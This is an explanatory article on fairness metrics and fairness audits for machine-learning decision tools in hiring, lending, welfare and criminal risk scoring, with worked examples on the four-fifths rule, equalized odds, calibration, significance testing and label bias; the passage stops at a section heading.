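# Statistical fairness metrics and process-based auditing of deployed machine-learning systems

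## Fairness metrics and fairness audits explained

A fairness metric measures how much a system's decisions or errors differ across groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. A fairness audit examines whether a system disadvantages some of those groups. The auditor may rely on fairness metrics, on records of how people built and ran the system, or on both. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. Employers use these models to sort job applicants, lenders to decide on loans, welfare agencies to pick out claims for investigation, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

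After the US Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers spent more than a decade debating competing definitions of a fair decision, but most had dropped the subject by the end of the 1970s without settling it. Interest returned in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, recounts that ProPublica found Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool treated the two groups alike on a different metric. Chouldechova's own analysis of the data supported both findings.

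### From data to decision

Hiring is a convenient example of where such numbers come from. Suppose an employer has more applicants than it can interview and buys a screening tool. The company that builds the tool is the vendor, and the employer, which uses it to make decisions, is the deployer. The vendor starts with past applicants' or employees' CVs, their test answers and a label for each person. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that the vendor tests it against, such as a manager's rating after one year in the job. The model learns from these records to score new applications. The deployer then sets a threshold, say 60 out of 100, and the tool recommends everyone above it for interview. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. A lower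 threshold lets through more of the good candidates but also more of the poor ones.

A recruiter often reviews the tool's recommendation before the decision, and recruiters differ in how closely they follow it. *The Rules of the City of New York* cover a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgment. Months after the decision, the employer sees how well the new employees do the job, but it seldom learns how the other applicants would have done. The new records may become training data for the next version of the tool, a cycle that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call the machine learning loop.

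Unfairness can enter at any link of this chain. *Bias and Fairness*, by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, gives the example of a data-loading program that drops every record containing special characters, which excludes people whose names have accents or tildes. Labels can also introduce unfairness. A study of reoffending may use new arrests to stand in for new crimes, but arrests also depend on where police patrol. At the far end of the chain, a hiring manager might trust the screening tool when it rejects women and overrule it when it rejects men. A metric computed from the tool's scores would miss this, while one computed from the final interview list would reflect it but could not separate the manager's contribution from the tool's.

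### Counting decisions and errors

Most fairness metrics start from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what the system predicted about them and what was actually true. In hiring, a true positive is a qualified applicant the system selects, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant it selects. A false negative is a qualified applicant it rejects, and a true negative is an unqualified applicant it rejects. "Positive" refers only to the system's prediction, which can be good for the person, as when an applicant is selected, or bad, as when COMPAS rates a defendant as high risk.

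Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 applicants each. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300. In both groups, the system selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives, FP) | 100 | 140 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
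| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 560 |
| All applicants (n) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These counts give five rates. The base rate is the share of applicants in a group who truly have the outcome. The other four rates describe what the system did with the applicants.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 50% | 38% |
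| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63% |

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. The online text *Group Fairness Metrics* sorts the criteria into three families, by whether they compare selections, errors, or the meaning of a score. The system above does well on the error criteria and badly on the other two families.

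### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of selection for a member of group A. With 50% on one side and 38% on the other, the system fails.

Exact equality is rare, so auditors usually report how far apart the rates are. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

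impact ratio for B = 38% / 50% = 0.76

Some tools produce scores without a clear cutoff for selection. For these, New York City instead uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. It then divides one group's rate by another's in the same way.

The four-fifths rule turns the ratio into a test. It is a rule of thumb in US employment law, and the EEOC (2024), the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, carries it in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978. Federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. As a formula:

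selection rate of the group / highest selection rate < 0.8

Group B's ratio of 0.76 is below 0.8, but the guidelines do not treat 0.8 as a strict cutoff. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's own actions discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive has made the applicant pool untypical. With 100 applicants in each group, 50 and 38 selections would give the same ratio of 0.76, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in eleven even if the system favoured neither group. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

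The rule's legal standing is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch from within the Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion did not itself change the statute or the regulations. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM, the human-resources association, that private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. Outside federal law, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) also based its bias audits on the ratio.

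Selection rates are practical for auditors because computing them requires only the decisions and each person's group. But Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, object that demographic parity lets a system pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. In the example, 20 more selections from B would raise the impact ratio to 0.80, whether the employer took them from the 60 qualified people the system rejected or the 560 unqualified ones. They also object that demographic parity can conflict with accuracy. A system that made no mistakes would select 500 people from A and 300 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.60, which is lower than the flawed system's. How much this matters depends on whether the "qualified" label can be trusted, which selection rates cannot establish.

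### Errors, predictions and scores

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative. It requires that the system treat people with the same true outcome alike, whichever group they belong to:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

In other words, both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must match across groups. The example meets both conditions, with rates of 80% and 20%. A perfectly accurate system would always meet them, which is one reason the three researchers preferred this criterion to demographic parity. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, that keeps only the first condition, so qualified people should have the same chance in every group. The drawback is that an auditor must know who was qualified, even among the people the employer turned away.

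Predictive parity looks at the same decisions from the employer's side. It requires equal precision, so that selection means the same thing in each group:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

The example fails predictive parity. Of the 500 people selected from A, 400 (80%) are qualified, compared with 240 of the 380 (63%) selected from B. A manager who interviewed everyone on the list might think less of group B as a result, even though the system's error rates are the same for both groups. The gap arises because B has more unqualified applicants and fewer qualified ones, so the same 20% error rate produces more false positives and fewer true positives. More generally, when base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot in general satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

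Calibration applies to the score before anyone sets a threshold. If the score is a probability, then for every value s:

P(qualified | score = s, A) = P(qualified | score = s, B) = s

In each group, then, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be qualified. Chouldechova uses a looser definition that requires only the first equality, so a score may be too high or too low as long as it is wrong by the same amount in every group. A lecture from Carnegie Mellon University describes calibration as "a very weak requirement" but adds that some systems still fail to meet it.

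A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once the deployer sets a threshold. Suppose that everyone above the threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and that in both groups 60% of people with the lower score and 90% of people with the higher score are qualified. If three-quarters of the people selected from A have the higher score, about 83% of them will be qualified. If only a quarter of those selected from B have it, about 68% will be. The system in the two-group example gives only a yes or a no. Treated as a score with two values, that answer is uncalibrated because the share of qualified applicants differs between the groups both among those selected and among those rejected, where it is 20% in A and about 10% in B.

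Two other definitions of fairness apply to individuals instead of comparing rates between groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, requires that similar people be treated similarly, which depends on an agreed measure of similarity for the task. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. This definition needs a causal model of how group membership affects a person's other characteristics.

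### What a fairness claim must name

The example system is fair by equalized odds and unfair by three other standards, so the statement "the tool is fair" has no definite meaning by itself. A fairness claim must specify the system, its use, the groups compared, the type of disadvantage ruled out, and the period covered before an auditor can check it. For example, an auditor could check the claim that version 4 of the screening tool, used with a threshold of 60 to choose warehouse applicants for interview during 2025, rejected qualified applicants from group B no more often than qualified applicants from group A. The figures above would support that claim but refute the claim that the tool selected the two groups at similar rates.

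The description of the system has to include the version and the threshold, because a change in either can change every rate in the table. The use matters because the same score can be used for different purposes. Under the EEOC guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using it to rank candidates. The groups matter because results for some groups don't show how the system treats others. The EEOC guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity and leave age and disability to other laws, so an employer could follow them fully without knowing how its tool treats applicants over 60. The period matters because applicants, jobs and policies change. It also determines which data an auditor may use. New York City distinguishes historical data, which come from employers' actual use of a tool, from test data, which come from any other source.

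The harm is the part that people most often leave out, and it determines the choice of metric. Rodolfa and colleagues separate punitive uses, such as denying bail, from assistive ones, such as offering a food subsidy. A punitive system harms people by wrongly flagging them, so false positives deserve most attention, while an assistive system harms people by passing them over, so false negatives matter most. Hiring resembles the assistive case from the applicant's side, since the people harmed are the 100 qualified applicants in A and the 60 in B whom the system rejected. Even when people agree on the harm, they can disagree about what counts as fair. For wrongful denial of bail, Rodolfa and colleagues list four readings, which compare groups by the number of people wrongly denied, each person's chance of being wrongly denied, the share of people in jail who were wrongly denied, and the chance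 of denial among those who deserved release. All four sound reasonable, but in general no system can satisfy them all.

### Kinds of audit and auditor

An outcome audit computes metrics from a system's decisions or outputs. For the example system, an outcome auditor would ask for a list of applicants with their groups, the tool's recommendation for each and, if anyone has it, evidence of who was qualified. A process-based audit examines records and practices to learn how people specified, built, tested, used and monitored the system. A process auditor would ask why the vendor chose managers' ratings as the label, what the training data left out, which tests the tool failed, who set the threshold at 60, what the employer told its recruiters about the scores, and what happened when an applicant complained.

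Fairness metrics and process audits miss different problems. Hardt and colleagues describe both their own criterion and tests such as demographic parity as "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of group, prediction and outcome. Two systems with identical statistics therefore get identical results, even if they work differently inside. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how this can mislead. A model may favour a group based on one feature and penalise it based on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals while individuals still face different rules. Examining the model could reveal this. However, even the most complete audit file on the example system would not contain the figure of 0.76 unless somebody had counted the decisions.

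US hiring law has long combined metrics and audits, starting with the metric. Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer keeps records of how its selection procedures affect each group. If those records show adverse impact, the employer must normally validate the procedure by showing that it measures or predicts what the employer uses it for. The evidence may show that test scores correlate with important elements of job performance, that the test's content represents the work, or that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. The employer should also look for an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact. If the overall process shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually will not ask the employer to validate its parts. If the employer kept no impact data, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data when the group is also under-represented in the job.

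Auditors differ in their ties to the organisation they examine. An internal auditor works for the vendor or deployer and can often see source code, training data and the people who made the choices, but answers to the same management. A commissioned auditor is an outside firm that the vendor or deployer hires, usually under a contract that sets what the firm may examine and publish. An independent auditor, in the strict sense, has no such tie, and may be a regulator, academic or journalist. Independent auditors tend to have less access. ProPublica could calculate error rates from COMPAS scores and court outcomes, but a process-based audit needs documents that a company may refuse to hand over unless a law compels it.

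Laws may define "independent" more loosely. New York City disqualifies anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the vendor or the employer or a financial interest in them. The definition doesn't restrict who chooses or pays the auditor, so a firm commissioned by the vendor or the employer can qualify.

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about which evidence to trust. Some think measured outcomes should decide, because a system that selects one group far less often, or makes more mistakes about it, does harm however well it is documented. Critics of the metrics reply that the labels and categories used to calculate them come from an unequal society, and that a system can reach any chosen figure and still be unjust. Others give more weight to how an organisation specified, built, tested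 and monitored its system, because records of that work can reveal a fault before it harms anyone and can explain a bad figure later. The most sceptical view is that both kinds of audit lend respectability to systems that nobody should deploy, especially when the company being audited chooses the auditor and the questions. Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts: whether one system can meet several criteria at once, how much a single figure hides, how easily a company can influence its own result, whether results from before release still hold in use, and what audit laws have achieved.

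## The case for judging systems by measured outcomes

People who prioritize measured outcomes focus on what happens to applicants and claimants. A rejected applicant experiences the decision but never sees the vendor's design documents or learns what the employer intended. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, makes this case for hiring in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She warns that tools that can't be shown to predict job performance quietly turn away capable people on a large scale.

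Measuring outcomes also makes it possible to disprove a vendor's claim that its tool is unbiased, which is otherwise hard to dispute. Outsiders can often take these measurements without the vendor's permission or source code, as ProPublica did with COMPAS scores and court records.

### How a low ratio starts an inquiry

US employment law has judged hiring practices partly by their results since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required new employees in all but its lowest-paid department to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones, and the company had no evidence that either predicted job performance. The Court ruled unanimously against the company without requiring proof that it meant to discriminate. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies set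 out a procedure for applying this principle in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

Under the guidelines, a low impact ratio doesn't prove discrimination, but it obliges the employer to validate the procedure or justify it in another way that federal law allows. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers about the rules, describes the four-fifths rule as a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. In one example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white hiring rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the last indicates adverse impact. The other two don't rule out unlawful discrimination, which other evidence can show at any ratio.

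Once the overall process shows adverse impact, the employer examines each step. It needs validity evidence for any step that has an adverse impact itself and that it wants to keep unchanged. The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the Labor Department's copy of the rules, also lets an employer change the procedure until the impact disappears. Validity evidence has no fixed expiry date, but it can go out of date as the job or the labour market changes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an employer whose process had an adverse impact in an earlier year should still keep information on each component of the process, even after the impact is gone.

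Burrows describes a 2021 case in which the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers solely because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the same work successfully. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) later discussed how the same analysis may apply to selection tools that use AI.

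This arrangement also has a gap, because it demands no evidence for a worthless test that rejects every group at the same rate. The Justice Department has the opposite complaint, that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, and the EEOC projected in its agenda that a final rule would rescind them in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified impact, and that employers may use any requirement that is truly job-related if no less discriminatory alternative exists.

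### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known case of a published disparity followed by change comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++), that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The researchers collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded each person's skin on a scale dermatologists use, and ran the photographs through the companies' commercial services.

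The three programs misclassified between 6% and 12% of all the photographs. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The Uniform Guidelines would not have required this comparison. The EEOC compares men with women and racial groups with one another, and it states in its questions and answers that employers have no obligation to compare combined groups such as Black women. It reasons that a procedure fair to each sex and race is unlikely to harm a subgroup.

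In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first results appeared. All three companies had released new versions by then. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
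| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for falls in error rates this large. It is harder to establish whether publishing the results caused them. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, a rough comparison group, had error rates close to those of the named companies in 2017, which suggests that the falls were not just part of an industry-wide improvement. But nobody had tested the two earlier, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which kind of photograph the researchers would use, and a better score on portraits of politicians doesn't guarantee a similar gain on other pictures. Even so, the researchers showed, without inside information, that the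 2017 versions did not work equally well for everyone.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A metric can also help a company choose what to build. The guidelines ask employers to look for an equally valid, less harmful alternative. With a paper test, this could mean commissioning a new one, whereas a machine-learning model may just need to be retrained. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals, depending on choices such as which features to include or which random starting values to use. Because some of these models will have less adverse impact than others, Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for the less harmful ones.

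The example system from the previous section, listed below as the first model, shows how this could work. Suppose the vendor trains a second model on the same data with these results:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A (of whom qualified) | 500 (400) | 480 (390) |
| Selected from B (of whom qualified) | 380 (240) | 400 (250) |
| Total selected (of whom qualified) | 880 (640) | 880 (640) |
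| Correct decisions, of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The employer interviews the same number of people under either model and finds the same number of qualified ones. A vendor that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second model and might never notice the alternative. Some vendors check more than accuracy. For example, pymetrics, which sells game-based hiring tests, checked its candidate models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them.

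The search has drawbacks. Ten qualified people from A lose an interview that the first model would have given them, while ten from B gain one. The second model also no longer meets equalized odds, since it selects 78% of the qualified applicants in A and 83% of those in B, so the vendor must decide which metric to search on. A vendor that trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best ratio will also tend to pick one whose ratio is partly due to chance in the test data. To find out how much of the improvement is real, the vendor has to measure the chosen model again on people it didn't use in the search.

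### What a metric establishes

A metric measures the size of a difference between groups for a given population, threshold and period. If it compares errors, the result also depends on the label. In the example, the claim that the tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in each group holds only for the vendor's definition of "qualified". If the vendor defined "qualified" by sales figures instead of managers' ratings, the same decisions could produce a different error rate in each group.

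A ratio of 0.76 does not show what caused the difference. The tool may penalise gaps in employment that have nothing to do with the job, fewer applicants from B may hold a licence that the job legally requires, or a recruiting campaign may have brought in many applicants from B who were new to the field. The employer would need to change the tool in the first case and perhaps nothing in the second. A metric also does not show whether a difference is justified, which depends on what the job demands and whether a less harmful alternative exists.

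Defenders of outcome measurement can accept all this. An outsider who finds a gap usually can't explain it, but the vendor and the employer have records that might. The procedure in the guidelines reflects this by using the count to identify a gap that needs explaining and requiring the employer to explain it.

### Size and significance

The ratio of 0.76 is an exact description of the decisions the tool made about one set of applicants. It becomes an estimate when somebody uses it to describe how the tool tends to treat the two groups, because another year's applicants would have produced a somewhat different number. A significance test asks how often a gap at least as wide would appear by chance if the tool's underlying selection rates were equal. For two selection rates, the usual test statistic is:

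z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

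Size and significance can disagree. In both cases below, the employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from the larger or equal-sized comparison group.

| | 19 of 50 selected | 430 of 1,000 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 38% | 43% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| z | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Probability of a gap this wide by chance | about 10% | about 0.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.53 to 1.09 | 0.78 to 0.95 |

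The first result fails the four-fifths rule but isn't statistically significant, while the second passes the rule but is very hard to explain by chance. The confidence intervals, which show the true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, are more informative than either test result. In the first case, the tool might be selecting the smaller group at half the rate of the larger one, or slightly favouring it. In the second case, the tool almost certainly disadvantages the second group, but the true ratio could be above or below four-fifths.

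The federal agencies anticipated both situations. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate, so the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence. In another example, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94, yet the agencies would find adverse impact because the figures come from a large national sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

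The agencies decided against replacing the four-fifths rule with significance alone because, in a small sample, a test will often miss even a large real difference. If an employer has 1,000 applicants from one group and 50 from another, and selects half of the larger group, the gap is significant only when it selects 17 or fewer of the 50, a selection-rate ratio of 0.68 or less. Ferrara uses the term "resolution limit of fairness" for the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. The problem gets worse when auditors divide people by several characteristics at once, since each combination contains fewer people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible gaps, which narrows as data accumulate but is still wide for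 a very small group.

How an auditor treats an inconclusive result can matter more than the choice of test. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a model from flagging a group. They certify a model as fair if a test finds the data compatible with no disparity at all. They flag a group only if there is evidence that its disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand, and they correct for the number of groups. Without that correction, an auditor who tested 20 groups at the 5% level would expect about one false alarm even if the system treated them all alike.

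The certification rule is easy to pass with little data. The 19-of-50 result would pass, although the true ratio could be as low as 0.53, and a vendor that tested ten people per group would pass almost every time. A stricter auditor would shift the burden of proof to the vendor and certify a system only when the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.8, neither result in the table would then be certified, though the second would come close.

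### When a gap justifies action

An employer that finds a gap still has to decide what to do about it. Retraining a model costs money and may make its predictions worse, but leaving a real disparity in place harms people. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule based on the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a level worth acting on, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. The rule recommends changing the system, monitoring it, collecting more data, or doing nothing for now. The amount of evidence required depends on the setting, including the cost of acting and the harm from delay.

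Fan and Wang first tried the rule on simulated data, where they knew which disparities were real. Acting on the size of the gap alone produced false alarms in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of the real problems. A rule based only on confidence intervals reduced false alarms to 23% but missed 45% of the real problems. Their combined rule reduced the two error rates to about 4% and 5%.

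Fan and Wang then applied the rule to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Based on the gap alone, they would have recommended changing the model in 32 of them. After weighing the rest of the evidence, they recommended changes in only 8. For the other 24, they recommended collecting more data in 20 and monitoring in 4. The result shows how often a gap rests on thin evidence, but not whether the new recommendations were better, because nobody knows the right answer for these datasets. None of the audits followed a deployed system over time.

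The rule did worst in simulations where real disparities were very rare. Its average loss there, counting both false alarms and missed problems, was about 54% higher than that of the best rule for those conditions, because the evidence it required accumulated slowly. For rare but serious harms, Fan and Wang suggest combining data from several sources, deliberately sampling more people from small groups, or taking precautionary action.

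For small numbers, the guidelines similarly suggest looking at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If the employer that selected 19 of 50 applicants from the smaller group had the same selection rates for a second year, the combined totals would be 38 of 100 against 1,000 of 2,000, and z would rise to about 2.3, making the gap statistically significant. If the gap was not due to chance, about six more people from the smaller group would have missed an interview during the second year.

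## The case that fairness metrics measure the wrong thing

Critics argue that a fairness metric can measure the wrong thing even when there is enough data to estimate it precisely. They say that error rates depend on the mix of people in each group as well as on how the system treats them, and that any faults in the labels carry over to the metrics computed from them. Some go further and argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, so nobody can establish it from a model's outputs alone.

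### Unequal errors under one rule

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend a simple rule: estimate everyone's risk as accurately as possible, then apply the same threshold to all. Costs and benefits determine the threshold. Suppose a welfare agency scores each claim for the probability that it contains an overpayment. An investigation is worthwhile if:

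probability of an overpayment × benefit of finding it > cost of investigating

The threshold is therefore the cost divided by the benefit. If finding an overpayment is worth twice what an investigation costs, including the strain on the claimant, the agency should investigate every claim that scores above 0.5. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated and take only two values, 0.6 and 0.1.

| | Group A | Group B |
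|---|---|---|
| Claims at 0.6, all investigated | 100 | 50 |
| of which overpaid / correct | 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 |
| Claims at 0.1, none investigated | 100 | 150 |
| of which overpaid / correct | 10 / 90 | 15 / 135 |
| False positive rate | 40 / 130 = 31% | 20 / 155 = 13% |
| False negative rate | 10 / 70 = 14% | 15 / 45 = 33% |

The agency treats any two claims with the same risk alike, yet both error rates differ between the groups by a factor of more than two. They differ because the groups have different risk distributions, meaning different shares of people at each level of risk. An error rate averages over people far from the threshold as well as near it, but whether both groups face the same standard depends on how the agency treats the people near it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Precision is the same for both groups here, at 60%, because everyone above the threshold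 has the same score. With more varied scores, it would usually differ too.

To equalize the false positive rates, the agency would have to abandon the common threshold. It could drop 58 of its 100 investigations in group A, missing about 35 overpayments, while still investigating every claim in group B with the same score. Or it could investigate 31 low-risk claimants in group B, about 28 of whom received the right amount, which would help no one in group A.

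Corbett-Davies and Goel made a similar calculation with the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They supposed that a court should detain everyone whose risk exceeds 25%. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (The paper attaches these figures to the opposite groups, but only this order fits its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) Both groups could be worse off, because the court would jail more low-risk white defendants and release more high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often come from their own communities.

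A higher false positive rate for a group doesn't show that a model predicts less well for that group. One measure of predictive quality is the AUC, the probability that a random person who reoffends scores higher than a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Broward County it was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the scores of Black defendants less informative by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together, their false positive rate fell, but it matched the white rate only once their AUC had dropped to 0.57. The rate can also change when the model and its decisions stay the same. If 100 more low-risk people from group A claimed the welfare benefit, the group's false positive rate would fall from 31% to 18%, even though the agency would investigate the same people.

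Calibration has a different weakness, which is that scores can satisfy it while ignoring relevant information about individuals. A bank could score loan applicants only by the default rate in their neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. In the welfare example, giving everyone in group A the group's average score of 0.35 would also preserve calibration, but the agency would investigate nobody in group A.

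The paper's expanded 2023 version, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, applies the argument to college admissions. They prove that, for a college that values both academic preparation and diversity, common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that another feasible policy would beat on both counts. They recommend designing a system around its consequences instead. They also mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates.

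Defenders of error rates can accept the arithmetic and still object to the result. A correctly paid claimant in group A has a 31% chance of being investigated, compared with 13% in group B, and knowing the reason does not make the investigation less stressful. The agency could reduce this burden without holding the groups to different standards, by making investigations less intrusive or by collecting information that separates the 60 overpaid claims from the 40 correct ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that a society might choose different thresholds for different people, for example because jailing a single parent does more harm than jailing someone without children.

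Their rule also depends on accurate scores. If the agency checked group A's claims more closely in the past, it would have found more of that group's overpayments, and a model trained on those records might give a score of 0.6 to claims whose real risk is 0.4. A single threshold would then flag group A's claims at a lower real risk than other claims. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error "label bias" and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

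### What a label stands for

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat label bias as a measurement problem. Nobody can directly observe a defendant's risk of reoffending or an applicant's quality as an employee. Social scientists call these constructs and operationalize them by choosing something observable to stand in for them. The COMPAS documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives an example from hiring. If a developer uses past salary to represent an employee's quality, the label carries existing pay gaps by gender and race into the model.

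Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | One teacher's effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant, and nothing else? | Income alone leaves out wealth and education as parts of socioeconomic status |
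| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low effectiveness score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | A patient's medical costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally healthy |
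| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | People with lower socioeconomic status should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the results? | A UK benefits system could count two monthly wages as one month's income and cut payments |

Most fairness metrics test none of these. Strictly, the false positive rate for COMPAS is the share of people not later arrested whom the tool had rated high-risk. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the model learns from distorted records, and the auditor then evaluates it against those same records.

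Jacobs and Wallach apply the same analysis to fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in conflicting ways. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values, namely whether errors should fall equally on both groups or a score should mean the same thing in each. Arguing in mathematical terms made it harder for the people most affected to take part. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) makes a similar complaint about newer systems, for which researchers often devise a measure before defining what unfairness means in the setting.

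### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

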